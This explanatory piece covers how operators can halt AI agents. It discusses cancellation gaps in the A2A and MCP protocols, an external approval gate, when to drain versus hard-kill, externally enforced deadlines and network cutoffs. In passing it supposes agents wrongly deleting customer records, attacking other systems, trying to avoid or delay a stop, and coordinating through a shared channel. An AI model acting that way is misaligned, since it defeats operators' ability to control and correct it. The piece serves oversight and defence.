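The standards that connect agents to other services don't guarantee that a task will stop when it is canceled. According to *Airlock* (2026), the A2A protocol, which lets agents give each other tasks, states that "success is not guaranteed" when canceling a task. It also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to cancel tasks one by one. Under MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation.

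Khan's solution is a separate gate that every outside action must pass through. The gate holds an action until someone approves it, blocks repeats, and refuses everything from a canceled task. It added about a millisecond to each change and prevented all the failures in the tests. It can't block actions that bypass it, so the operator also has to close off direct network access.

### When to wait and when to kill

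The main harm from a hard kill of a training run is lost work. An agent that saves after every step usually loses only seconds of work, but the operator may not know whether its last action took effect.

Waiting for a safe point usually avoids that doubt and often takes little time. In the Crab tests with Claude Code, the median wait for the model's reply was 3.1 seconds per step, while the tools took a median of 0.4 seconds. An order to stop will therefore often arrive when no tool is running, and the harness can then throw away the model's reply, save and exit.

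If a tool is running, a drain makes sense when the agent is doing what it should and an interruption could leave the work in a bad state, such as when moving files, updating a database or sending a payment. The harness should start nothing new, let the current action finish, record the result and save.

A hard kill is better when the agent's current action is doing the damage. If an agent is wrongly deleting 50,000 customer records and has deleted 2,000, waiting for a safe point means losing the other 48,000. A hard kill is also better if the agent seems to be attacking another system or trying to avoid the stop, because a drain gives it more time. If several agents are working together, the operator needs to stop all of them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that, in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, cutting the channel through which the agents communicated would have been another way to intervene.

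In less clear cases, the operator can set a deadline, such as 30 seconds, and kill the agent if it hasn't reached a safe point by then. Something outside the agent has to enforce the deadline, because the agent could otherwise delay the stop by starting a long action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends stop controls outside the agent's own reasoning, with responses ranging from slowing the agent down to ending it.

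Blocking the agent's network access can be a useful first response, since it prevents new actions outside the sandbox while leaving the sandbox intact for investigators. It may also interrupt a payment halfway, so the operator still has to check what happened.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* argues that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on which part of the system stopped and what the operator preserved. It also argues that no halt can undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. The Singapore document makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing those effects where necessary.

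Before a hard kill, the operator should turn off automatic recovery, or the restored agent may repeat the action that the operator was trying to stop. If the task is to continue later, someone should first check the log against the records of the bank, mail server or other service involved, and find out whether each action with no recorded result took place.
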